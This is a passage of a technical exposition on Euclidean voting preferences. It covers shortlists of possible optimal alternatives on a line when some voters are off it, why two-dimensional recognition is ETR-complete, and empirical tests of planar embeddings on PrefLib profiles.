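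Take an alternative p and any alternative q to its right, at distance D. Compare the total distances of the two:

- Voters on the line whose favourite is to the left of p are themselves to the left of p, so each is farther from q by exactly D.
- Voters on the line whose favourite is p are nearer to p.
- Voters on the line whose favourite is to the right of p are nearer to q by at most D.
- The k other voters are nearer to q by at most D each.

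If l voters on the line have their favourite to the left of p and r have theirs to the right, the total for q is higher than the total for p by at least (l − r − k)D. So if l − r is at least k, nothing to the right of p can beat p. Similarly, nothing to the left of p can beat it if r − l is at least k. With k = 0, this gives the original shortlist. For the seven example ballots, the numbers are:

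| Alternative | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites to the left (l) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Favourites to the right (r) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| l − r | −7 | −5 | −1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The shortlist runs from the last alternative where l − r is at most −k to the first where it is at least k:

| Voters off the line (k) | Shortlist |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | c, d |
| 2 or 3 | b, c, d |
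| 4 or 5 | b, c, d, e |
| 6 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 7 or more | all six |

Adding one voter anywhere doesn't change which candidates can be optimal, but adding two can make b optimal. The seven ballots fit an embedding with a to f at −11, 0, 10, 12, 22 and 33.5 and voters 5, 3, 7, 1, 6, 2 and 4 at −3, −0.25, 5.1, 6.1, 11.1, 16.9 and 22. The total distances are about 64 for b, 52 for c and 56 for d. If two more voters are located at b and fill in their ballots at random, b's total stays at 64, while c's rises to 72 and d's to 80.

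The effect of k depends on how many first choices separate neighbouring alternatives. If 1,000 voters on the line split their first choices equally among five alternatives, l − r is −400 at the second alternative, 0 at the third and 400 at the fourth. With no voters off the line, the third is certain to be optimal. With 1 to 400 voters off the line, the shortlist consists of the middle three. When few first choices separate many of the alternatives, a few voters off the line can add several alternatives to the shortlist.

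If the k voters are off the line but their ballots are truthful, the counter can use those ballots. Only those of the k voters who prefer q to p can help q, so only they count towards k in that comparison. In the case of the eighth voter, this leaves a shortlist of c and d whether voter 6 or the eighth voter is off the line. If it is the eighth voter, c and d remain, as in the table. If it is voter 6, the other seven have two favourites on each side of c. Voter 6 prefers c to a and b, so neither can beat c, but prefers d to c, so d stays.

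### Why a second dimension is not a simple repair

Placing voters and alternatives in a plane allows many more ballots. Six alternatives can produce up to 101 different ballots in a plane, compared with 16 on a line. But a plane lacks the properties that made the line useful.

In a plane, a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed, because the Condorcet cycle, like every profile on three alternatives, fits a plane. There is also no median voter to start from, and all the alternatives may be possible optima, as in the earlier example with three alternatives.

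Recognition becomes much harder too. On a line, a voter at v is nearer to a than to b exactly when (b − a)(a + b − 2v) is positive. Once the axis fixes the sign of b − a, this condition is linear in the unknown positions. In a plane, the condition is that a sum of two such products, one for each coordinate, is positive, and no order of the alternatives removes the products of unknowns.

*Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* proves that the problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that ask whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. It is therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The proof starts from another problem that is complete for this class, which asks whether some set of straight lines can divide the plane into regions with prescribed positions relative to each line.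 It creates a pair of alternatives for every line and a voter for every region, and each voter's preference within a pair determines which side of the line the voter must be on. All voters rank the pairs themselves in the same order, which an embedding can achieve by placing each pair much farther out than the one before.

Some profiles also require positions with exponentially many digits, so no algorithm can always write down an embedding in polynomial time, even when one exists.

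### Recognition in the plane in practice

Problems that are hard in theory may still be manageable for the profiles that occur in practice. Escoffier and colleagues tested 7,741 profiles from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Their algorithm first looks for proof that the profile cannot be embedded in a plane, such as a set of alternatives that the voters rank in more ways than a plane allows. If it finds none, it places the alternatives at random, lists the ballots that these positions can produce, and checks whether they include the profile. It repeats this for up to an hour. It proved that 91.5% of the profiles do not fit a plane, found embeddings for about 4%, and left 4.5% undecided.

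In PrefLib profiles with five alternatives, a single map fit at least 87% of the voters on average. The figure was 59% for six alternatives, 60% for seven and 42% for eight.

In *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025), Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues combined several methods to reduce the number of undecided profiles from 343 to 60. Two of the methods are fast ways to prove that no embedding exists.

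The first checks for three voters and eight alternatives, one of them central. For each of the seven non-empty groups of the three voters, there is an alternative that exactly this group prefers to the central one. This pattern cannot occur in a plane. For each voter, the circle centered on them and passing through the central alternative contains exactly the alternatives they prefer to it. The seven groups therefore need seven regions, and the area outside all the circles is an eighth. But three circles through a common point divide the plane into at most seven regions.

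The second method uses the outline of the electorate, the smallest convex shape that contains all voters. If only one voter prefers a to b, a straight line separates this voter from everyone else, so the voter must be at a corner of the outline. If two such voters are the only ones who share some other preference, they must be at neighbouring corners. A corner has only two neighbours, so if the ballots require a voter to have three, no embedding exists.

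For the remaining profiles, reduction rules first remove alternatives that cannot affect the answer, such as one that every voter ranks last. An integer program (a linear program whose unknowns must be whole numbers) checks whether any set of regions could satisfy the known geometric constraints. To find embeddings, a solver searches directly for positions within a small rectangle and doubles the rectangle's size whenever it finds no solution.

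| Result for 7,743 PrefLib profiles | Number |
|---|---|
| No embedding in a plane | 7,300 |
| Embedding found | 383 |
| Undecided | 60 |

For 98.7% of profiles, the fastest method for that profile took less than a second. The outline method by itself decided 7,128 profiles, and the three-circle method by itself decided 6,914. Most PrefLib profiles therefore fail to fit a plane for simple reasons, and a second dimension rarely turns an approximate fit into an exact one. The smallest undecided profiles have three voters and twelve alternatives, five voters and eight alternatives, or six voters and six alternatives.
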